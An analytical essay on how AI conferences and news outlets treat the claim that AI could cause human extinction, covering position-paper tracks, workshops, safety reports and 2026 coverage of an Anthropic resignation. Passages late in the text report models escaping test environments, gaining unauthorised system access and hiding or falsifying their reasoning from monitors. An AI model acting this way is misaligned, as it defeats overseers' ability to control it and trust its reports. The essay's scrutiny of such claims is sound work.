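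ICML's rules suit a disputed claim fairly well. In its 2026 call, the conference welcomed controversial topics and told reviewers to judge whether a position deserved more attention, even if they disagreed with it. Positions had to be falsifiable, so a paper on extinction would have to rest on smaller claims that could turn out to be wrong. Authors also had to answer at least one credible opposing view in the main text.

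In 2026, NeurIPS encouraged but did not require authors to include a section on opposing views. It also stated in its call for papers that the urgency or importance of a position "does not justify a lack of rigorous argument", a standard that applies to claims about extinction too.

A required section on opposing views is useful, but the author chooses and writes the objections. Mill wanted people to hear the other side from someone who believes it, and neither conference's call for papers provides for that.

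*Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports that the track received 657 submissions in its first year and that the chairs rejected 140 of them before review. Some had arguments the chairs could not follow, and many were really advertisements for a technical method. After withdrawals, 496 papers remained, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of them, about 8%. The chairs deliberately accepted few papers so that they could give each one more publicity. Authors complained that this narrowed the range of views, and the chairs agreed that later tracks should accept more.

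When a conference accepts one paper in twelve and promises to publicise it, readers will take acceptance of a contested claim as closer to an endorsement than the criteria intend. The chairs also rejected some technically excellent papers as unsuited to a broad discussion, so a rejection was weak evidence about the quality of an argument.

NeurIPS (2026) announced that its 2026 reviewers would give more weight to how well a position was argued and less to whether it would start a discussion. This is an improvement, because a paper about the end of humanity will start a discussion even if it is bad. The track then received 969 submissions and rejected 178 of them because AI had apparently written too much of the text. It asked for proof that the authors had written another 123 themselves.

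### What authors argue for

Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, examined 191 position papers from 2025 whose text and reviews were public. They used a language model to classify each paper by its main claim. A human annotator who had not seen the model's answers gave the same answer 81% of the time.

| What the authors mainly claimed | Papers | Share |
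|---|---|---|
| The field should improve something it already does | 143 | 74.9% |
| The field should take up something new | 33 | 17.3% |
| This is the present state of the field | 11 | 5.8% |
| This is where the field is heading, or what will matter | 4 | 2.1% |

A paper predicting that AI could cause extinction would probably belong in the last row, and one calling for the field to work on preventing it would probably belong in the second. Those two rows together hold only 37 papers across all subjects, so papers of either kind were scarce, though the classification does not show how many were about extinction.

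Yang and colleagues suspect that authors expect reviewers to prefer claims they can check. A reviewer can test whether a benchmark is faulty, but must make a judgement about the distant future to decide whether the field should change direction. The scores show little sign of this preference. On a ten-point scale, papers proposing something new averaged 6.29 and papers proposing improvements averaged 6.24, so reviewers may be more open to ambitious arguments than authors assume. But rejected papers that authors withdrew are not public, so the weakest ambitious papers could be missing from the comparison.

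Only one of the 191 papers stated explicitly what observation would undermine its position. Omitting this would be a bad habit in any field, and it is worse for claims about catastrophe, because supporters who never name a test can defend them indefinitely.

At least one paper arguing for the claim has passed review. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which ICML published in 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described a route to catastrophe that needs no sudden takeover. They argue that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, those systems depend less on people, which weakens the incentive to serve them. The changes reinforce one another because economic power shapes politics and culture, and culture shapes politics and the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way. Yann LeCun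 has offered the reassurance that progress will be gradual, but in their account gradual change is the source of the danger.

The position papers closest to the opposing side mostly dispute priorities or premises. At the same conference, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) gave a talk on their paper *Position: AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work*, in which they wanted to protect workers and move past the quarrel over existential risk. In a 2026 paper listed by ICML (2026), Ted Fujimoto and a co-author argued that attention to superintelligence may leave the immediate dangers of military AI unaddressed. People who think extinction is a real possibility could agree with both papers.

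Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani challenged a premise of the extinction claim, that AI abilities are growing exponentially. They fitted an S-shaped curve to data from the research organisation METR, which had reported exponential growth, and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. They presented this as a sign of how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, so the slowdown has not appeared.

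Swoboda and colleagues observed in 2025 that critics of the extinction claim appeared often in newspapers but rarely in scholarly journals. They found hardly any publications that argued against the claim systematically, though they named a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. Sceptics may feel that a detailed reply would dignify the claim, as many seismologists felt about Iben Browning's earthquake prediction, but not replying leaves the peer-reviewed literature to the people they disagree with.

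### Getting in by way of a workshop

Large conferences also host workshops, one-day meetings on a particular subject with their own organisers, speakers and papers. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid workshop proposals and accepted 102, or 22%.

The published criteria cover whether a workshop suits NeurIPS, how original and clear the proposal is, and its potential impact. Reviewers also considered the quality of the organisers and speakers, diversity, and practical arrangements. The conference invited 1,021 reviewers, of whom 353 agreed, and assigned at least two to each proposal. It did not select workshops by score alone, because it also wanted a balance between research areas and had limited rooms. No workshop could have more than eight organisers, and no one could be listed on more than two proposals.

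When a conference accepts a workshop, it in effect approves the organisers and a subject. The organisers then advertise for papers and decide which arguments appear. None of the 48 workshops announced for Sydney mentions extinction or existential risk in its title. Several deal with the safety of AI agents, and their speakers could raise the extinction claim without anyone on the main committee having considered it.

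Nate Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has used this route. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers by its staff and collaborators at an ICML workshop on technical AI governance, held in Seoul in July. Peter Barnett discussed how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. Robi Rahman calculated that developers could evade a limit on training by spreading the work over many small clusters of chips, using less than $4 billion of hardware for the highest threshold now in law. Aaron Scher examined more than 20 ways for countries to check that rivals were obeying limits on research. Naci Cankaya won the workshop's best paper award for showing that inspectors can reproduce an AI system's outputs exactly, which would let them verify what a data centre is running.

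A reviewer who considers Soares's forecast absurd could still vote for Cankaya's paper, because it contains a result that anyone can test. Accepting the sound parts of people's work without taking a view on the rest is a good way for a field to deal with those whose main claim it disputes. But outsiders may hear "MIRI wins award at ICML" and assume the conference has endorsed MIRI's view of the future.

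People who work on AI safety treat workshops as a mark of acceptance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) announced what the organisers called the first academic workshop on how neural networks work internally, and described the event as "a lagging indicator" that the subject was gaining legitimacy.

Other events draw on a conference's audience without its approval. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) advertises a meeting on the risks of AGI held on 6 July, in the same city and week as ICML, with its own programme committee. Newspaper readers might not realise that the two events were separate.

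### Invited talks

Conference organisers invite keynote speakers instead of taking applications. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page links to calls for more than a dozen kinds of contribution, from tutorials to creative work, but has no call for invited speakers. Someone the organisers never thought of inviting therefore has no reviews to complain about, as a rejected author would, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee discussed the extinction claim and decided against it or never discussed it.

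This makes the most prestigious platform the hardest to examine. In its posts on position papers, NeurIPS responded to disputes about low acceptance rates, late decisions, missing reviews, a suspected bias against technical subjects and text written by AI. The chairs mentioned no complaint about how they had treated the extinction claim. That is weak evidence of fairness, since it covers only the part of the programme that people can apply to.

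The 2009 session in Pasadena shows how an invited panel can mislead an audience without anyone intending it. The eight respected speakers were colleagues presenting a conclusion they had reached together, but the audience would naturally have taken them for a sample of expert opinion.

### The nearest thing to a standing assessment

A committee that wants to know what experts think can now consult the International AI Safety Report, the field's closest equivalent to the climate panel's assessments. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), appeared in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content, whereas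 governments approve the summary of each climate panel report line by line.

According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the experts wrote that AI systems might escape anyone's control if they became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. They added that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

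This wording is honest, and it is better than the AAAI's in 2009 because it names abilities that researchers can test for. But "varies widely" is not much help to an organiser with four seats to fill, because it could describe an evenly divided field or one with a few dissenters at each end. An organiser could learn who disagrees and why from signed dissents like those judges write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does at least cite work on both sides, including a RAND Corporation study of extinction risk from AI and a critical paper called "Talking Existential Risk into Being".

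Sceptics might object to Yoshua Bengio as chair because he had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction and argued for the motion in the Toronto debate. The size of the writing group and the nominations from 29 countries are some protection against the influence of his opinion. His opinion would matter more if the experts had endorsed a high probability, but they did not. It would also be hard to find a qualified chair with no opinion on the subject.

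### Kept out, or given too much room?

People who take the extinction claim seriously can complain that respectable venues ignored it for years, and the events of 2009 support them. That year, leading members of an AI society dismissed the risk of losing control of AI without publishing their reasons, and proposed telling the public not to worry. One of the two chairs later recalled that warnings from outside the field had seemed too alarmist. Until 2024, neither of the two big machine learning conferences had a track for papers that only argue a position.

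The lack of a track also shut out arguments about copyright and carbon emissions, which makes it weaker evidence that conferences singled out the extinction claim. Researchers with safety worries could also get attention by proposing experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) sorted possible accidents into five kinds and suggested how to study each, and Yang and colleagues say it shaped much of the later research. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" in which most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Other researchers had been reading his work for a decade by then, so it would be hard to call him an outsider.

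The opposite complaint is that the claim now gets more room than its evidence deserves. Several researchers said this in a conversation that AIhub (2023) published about five weeks after the one-sentence statement. Tom Dietterich, who had served on the 2009 panel, called the subject a distraction. He pointed out that donors worried about existential threats funded the organisations behind that year's open letters, and he compared the letters to politicians' fundraising appeals. He thought companies might also welcome rules that kept out competitors, though he accepted that Hinton and Bengio were sincere. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist, feared that talk of extinction would put people off joining the field.

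These are reasons to look closely at who is asking for a platform, but they are not evidence about the risk. Dietterich also said that existential threats are very hard to assess, which counts against confidence either way. He admitted he was stunned that he had not foreseen deepfakes, so the nearer dangers were not easy to predict either.

Sanmay Das, another participant, did not think AI was a danger on the scale of nuclear war, and he worried that money was distorting the debate. But he said that when people he greatly respected signed such a statement, "it does make me question myself". Levy would call the signatures higher-order evidence.

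Whether the claim gets too much room depends on where one looks, but it gets little on the official programmes. Extinction appears in none of the Sydney workshop titles, and the 2025 position papers were mostly about improving existing methods. That roughly matches the 3% of AI researchers who named existential risk as their main worry, but it is much less than the survey medians would justify if one also weighs the size of the possible loss.

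The claim gets far more attention at private gatherings. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) describes a conference in Berkeley that October, where a few hundred researchers, company executives, politicians and activists discussed whether people can keep control of AI. He sensed fear "bordering on panic" beneath the friendliness. A friend at a major AI company told him that the companies had plans to keep their systems under control for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan after that.

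Much of that conference ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. This allows employees to speak with a frankness that a learned society would struggle to match. But anonymous remarks are hard to question, and people mostly attend such meetings because they already think the subject is important. The AAAI's 2009 panel had the same weakness, except that its members were mostly sceptical. An organiser who wants a proper debate can easily find believers who have published on the subject, but may have to commission a paper from a sceptic.

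## How news organisations report the AI extinction claim

Most people will never attend an AI conference, so reporters largely decide what they hear about the AI extinction claim and who gets to answer it. A keynote speaker at such a conference might reach a few thousand people. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and warned of extinction. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his post had more than 150 million views within two days. By then he had also explained his fears to the television interviewer Anderson Cooper.

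### Two open letters in 2023

Journalists were writing about AI and extinction long before ChatGPT. A researcher at the University of Nottingham counted more than 2,000 English-language news articles on the subject published between 2005 and 2023, with a clear rise from about 2017. In 2023, two open letters made it a leading story. The Future of Life Institute called in March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in May. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) says the May statement appears to be the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to the risk.

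The May statement was a single sentence with no argument for reporters to examine, so the news was its famous signatories. Some reporters looked for opponents. The BBC's story on the statement quoted Arvind Narayanan, who said that present systems were nowhere near capable enough to cause such a disaster. Reuters' story on the March letter quoted a Swedish computer scientist who thought the signatories wanted to stir up hype. It also reported that Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, was the main funder of the institute behind the letter, through his foundation.

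Readers were less likely to learn how researchers' opinions were distributed, and one figure they did see was misleading. In March 2023 an essay in the *New York Times* said that half the researchers in a 2022 survey had put the chance of extinction, or something nearly as bad, at 10% or more. That was true only among the smaller group who answered a question about losing control of AI. The median answer to the general question was 5%.

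### A book and its reviewers

In September 2025 Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newspapers mostly judged it through reviews. Reviews are a good way to handle a contested claim because the reviewer has read the whole argument and can say where it fails, and nobody expects a second reviewer for balance.

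Some reviews of the book are more useful than others. Marcus says the *New York Times Book Review* dismissed it as being like Scientology. His own review, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, took the details more seriously. He thought the book worked as a call to take AI risk seriously, but found its account of how AI would wipe people out unconvincing. Readers can check that objection against the book, while the comparison with Scientology is mostly about the authors as people.

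Reviews of this book could also mislead readers about what other AI researchers think, which one sentence about the 2023 survey would have prevented. Soares and Yudkowsky are far more certain of disaster than the typical researcher in that survey. Someone who read only a scathing review might conclude that all worry about extinction is cultish, although the reviewer had refuted only its most extreme version.

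### A resignation and two dozen unnamed sources

Two of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

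In the Axios article *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quoted all three men at length. They gave one sentence to unnamed critics, who said that AI companies hype their products to raise their valuations and invite rules that would favour them. VandeHei and Allen answered that they had talked to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly frightened, and that they thought it "reckless not to take them seriously". But they also wrote that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", which is more candid than most coverage.

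The Associated Press was more restrained but quoted even fewer people. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quoted Coxon's posts but nobody who disagreed with them. Constantin did include an opponent, a Pentagon official who dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". But pairing AI researchers with a defence official suggests that scientists agree and only the military doubts them. Yann LeCun or Marcus would have represented the scientific disagreement better.

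Headlines simplified the claim further. CBS News ran *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, which was accurate but gave readers no way to tell whether Hubinger was typical. The 2023 survey, which set no ten-year limit, suggests that he was more worried than the median researcher but far from alone. In the headline of *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Zeteo promised nine experts who thought AI could kill everyone very soon. An editor could probably have quickly found nine sceptics too, and neither list would have shown readers which view was more common.

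Marcus thinks reporters should have separated what Coxon knew from what he was guessing. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could say what people there believed, but he had no special knowledge of how a war between humans and machines would go. A Fortune (2026) commentary similarly criticised his lack of detail, but suggested that his vagueness might make it easier for other researchers to speak up without having to prove everything.

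On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report named no critics of the companies and had far more sources, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both firms had unreleased models much more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

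Mills did report disagreement, but only among people close to the companies. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. She also quoted OpenAI, which said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic, which said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Readers can't tell from "many" and "some" whether the worried employees were a tenth of the staff or most of it. The two dozen sources weren't necessarily all worried employees, since Mills also spoke to people outside the companies.

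Employees who could lose their jobs have a good reason to stay anonymous. A reporter can protect them and still say how many sources worked at each company, how many had used the models themselves, and how many disagreed.

In one version of the headline, the models were "too powerful to ever release". The word "ever" overstated the report, because some of its sources thought the problem was fixable. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) retold the story the same day and illustrated it with a photograph of a march against AI extinction. By then the focus had shifted from whether companies could safely release their products to frightened people and the end of the world.

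### Does extinction dominate the news about AI?

Critics often complain that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide the best count of the harms that news articles mention, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. They used a language model to find the 16,312 articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories, with some articles falling into more than one.

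| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as breaches of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, including extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

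About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk. That is one in 14 of the articles about harm and fewer than 3% of all the articles about AI, in a period that includes both 2023 letters. On this evidence, the complaint that existential risk dominates coverage is wrong for both right-leaning and left-leaning outlets, though right-leaning ones mentioned it somewhat more often (9.1% against 6.8%).

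The count has weaknesses. Paywalls and missing pages prevented Allaham and his co-authors from collecting nearly three-quarters of the articles they had identified. The language model put about 15% of the 1,060 effects they checked in a plainly wrong category. An article that mentions extinction in its last paragraph also counts as much as one that puts it in the headline. But if extinction had dominated the news, these errors would have had to be enormous for the count to miss it.

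Using a broader category can easily produce a larger number. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries, found that 20.0% of American articles on AI's harms dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This category includes both the annihilation of humankind, which right-leaning outlets tended to stress, and chatbots with flimsy safeguards, which left-leaning outlets wrote about more. Quoting the 20% as the share given to extinction would therefore be badly wrong.

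Coverage became more anxious after the release of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and that warning language became up to three times as common. But such language can refer to deepfakes as well as extinction. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023. The study found that the papers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but disputed the idea that they had systematically hyped AI.

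The complaint would be fairer if it were about companies. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, an early study of six British news outlets, found that most articles about AI started from the industry's concerns and that industry supplied the largest group of sources. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring firm Carma, examined 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that 57% were positive and that chief executives were the most prominent group of commentators. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study of three newspapers, thinks that journalists served big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable and should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

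None of these studies covers the autumn of 2026. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that AI appeared in about a tenth of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026. If the earlier share of AI stories mentioning existential risk still held, about one in 360 of all news stories would mention it. But an average over years can hide a short surge in coverage. Extinction may well have dominated AI news in the days after Coxon's post, and people who remember those days could sincerely feel that reporters talk about nothing else.

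### Who gains from a warning?

Talk of extinction could serve the AI industry even if it doesn't dominate the news. Philip Ball calls it a story "imposed by the AI industry itself" in the subtitle of his *Prospect* essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the argument more fully in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the harms of automated decisions.

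Nicolas Kayser-Bril starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies do something new by talking about enormous future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a pause that none of them observed, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the May statement and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

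Von der Leyen could have wanted lighter rules for economic reasons, so the sequence is only suggestive. The March letter is also a poor example, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Kayser-Bril exaggerates how new the idea was to governments. He says official documents, including American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. But the White House's main report on AI that year did mention extinction, although it concluded that such fears should have little effect on policy.

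He thinks the companies more probably noticed that the story worked and pushed it than planned it in secret. That is plausible, but it assumes that talk of the future draws attention away from the present, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments with readers.

Later events make a pure marketing explanation harder to believe. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He also said that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private, whereas a publicity campaign would require them to sound more alarmed in public.

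Marcus accepts that many people at these companies believe what they say, but he thinks their warnings have enriched them, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI will kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues explain the investment differently. Neither explanation settles whether the warning is true.

### Why both sides should disclose their interests

The people who know most about unreleased AI systems work for the companies that build them. Ball thinks this employment makes them less reliable, whereas VandeHei and Allen think it makes them worth hearing. Both have a point. An employee may be the only person who can report how an unreleased model behaved, but has no similar advantage in predicting whether governments would respond in time. Editors who excluded everyone with a financial stake would lose their best witnesses, but they also need other sources to check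 what those witnesses say.

Disclosing financial interests is a reasonable compromise, but the disclosure has to include facts that complicate the story, such as that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still owned some in OpenAI. It is also unclear whether shareholders benefit from frightening people, since talk of extinction might raise a company's value by making its products sound powerful, or lower it by persuading governments to restrict them. Reporters should therefore say what someone owns without implying that it explains their opinion.

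People who play down the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and LeCun worked for Meta for years. The Pentagon official who dismissed Coxon's warning serves an administration that, as Huamani noted, is keen to beat China in AI. If readers learn that Hubinger works for Anthropic but not that Huang sells chips, they will discount only Hubinger's view, even though both men have an interest in the debate.

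Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticises reporters for rarely mentioning the biggest funders of groups concerned with extinction: the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. All three had also invested in Anthropic, so the industry and the people warning about it are less separate than either side suggests.

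News organisations should disclose their own interests as well. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to pay for four of Axios's local newsrooms, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles. Readers would want to know if a scientist had similar interests, though neither fact shows that the two outlets' reporting is biased.

### Tests, forecasts and arguments about the future

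A single news report on AI risk may describe something a model did, a scientist's estimate of the chance of disaster, and an argument about machines nobody has built. Huamani reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of testing environments that summer and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. She also quoted Coxon's claim that these models "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". A hurried reader could take the break-outs as proof of Coxon's prediction.

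| | Example from 2026 | What a reporter could ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour in tests** | Models broke out of their testing environments | Who ran the test, which safeguards were on, and how often did this happen? |
| **A forecast** | Hubinger's chance of more than 10% within a decade | What do other experts say, and what is the number based on? |
| **An argument about future systems** | A researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them | Which steps depend on abilities that no system has yet shown? |

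The break-outs are good evidence that the companies could not reliably contain the models they already had. That should make anyone less confident that they will contain better ones, but estimating the probability of extinction still requires an argument about what future models will do.

Sceptics can make the reverse mistake. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence", which is fair criticism of much of the September coverage. But he also includes loss of control among the industry's old warnings and says that none of them has come true, although both companies had by then announced that models had escaped from their tests. These losses of control were small and far from catastrophic, but they happened, even if the extinction forecast is weak.

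A harder case in Mills's report was her sources' claim that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Claims about observed behaviour are in principle the easiest to check, but nobody outside the companies could repeat these tests, and readers had to trust anonymous sources. A reporter should distinguish such a claim from a published experiment and ask the company to release the results.

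An argument about future AI systems can pass peer review and still be weak. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, in which Jascha Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Before writing "a study found" about one of these papers, a reporter should check whether its authors measured anything.

### Advice for reporters

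Some of the best-known guidance on AI for journalists is about using it rather than covering it. The Paris Charter, which Reporters Without Borders and its partners published in November 2023, sets out principles for newsrooms that use AI. The Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its stylebook in August 2023 and advised writers not to describe AI systems as if they were people. This advice is useful for stories about models that "escape" or "lie", because those words can suggest a motive that no test has shown. The BBC's rule of due weight also applies, as far as an editor can find out what experts think.

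In 2022 the academics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined more than 50 news articles about AI and published a list of 18 common mistakes. They warned reporters against treating company spokespeople as neutral, giving self-interested people an uncritical platform, and repeating claims that nobody could test. They were mainly worried about journalists exaggerating what AI could do, but reporters could apply the same advice to Hubinger's 10% and LeCun's "zero concerns".
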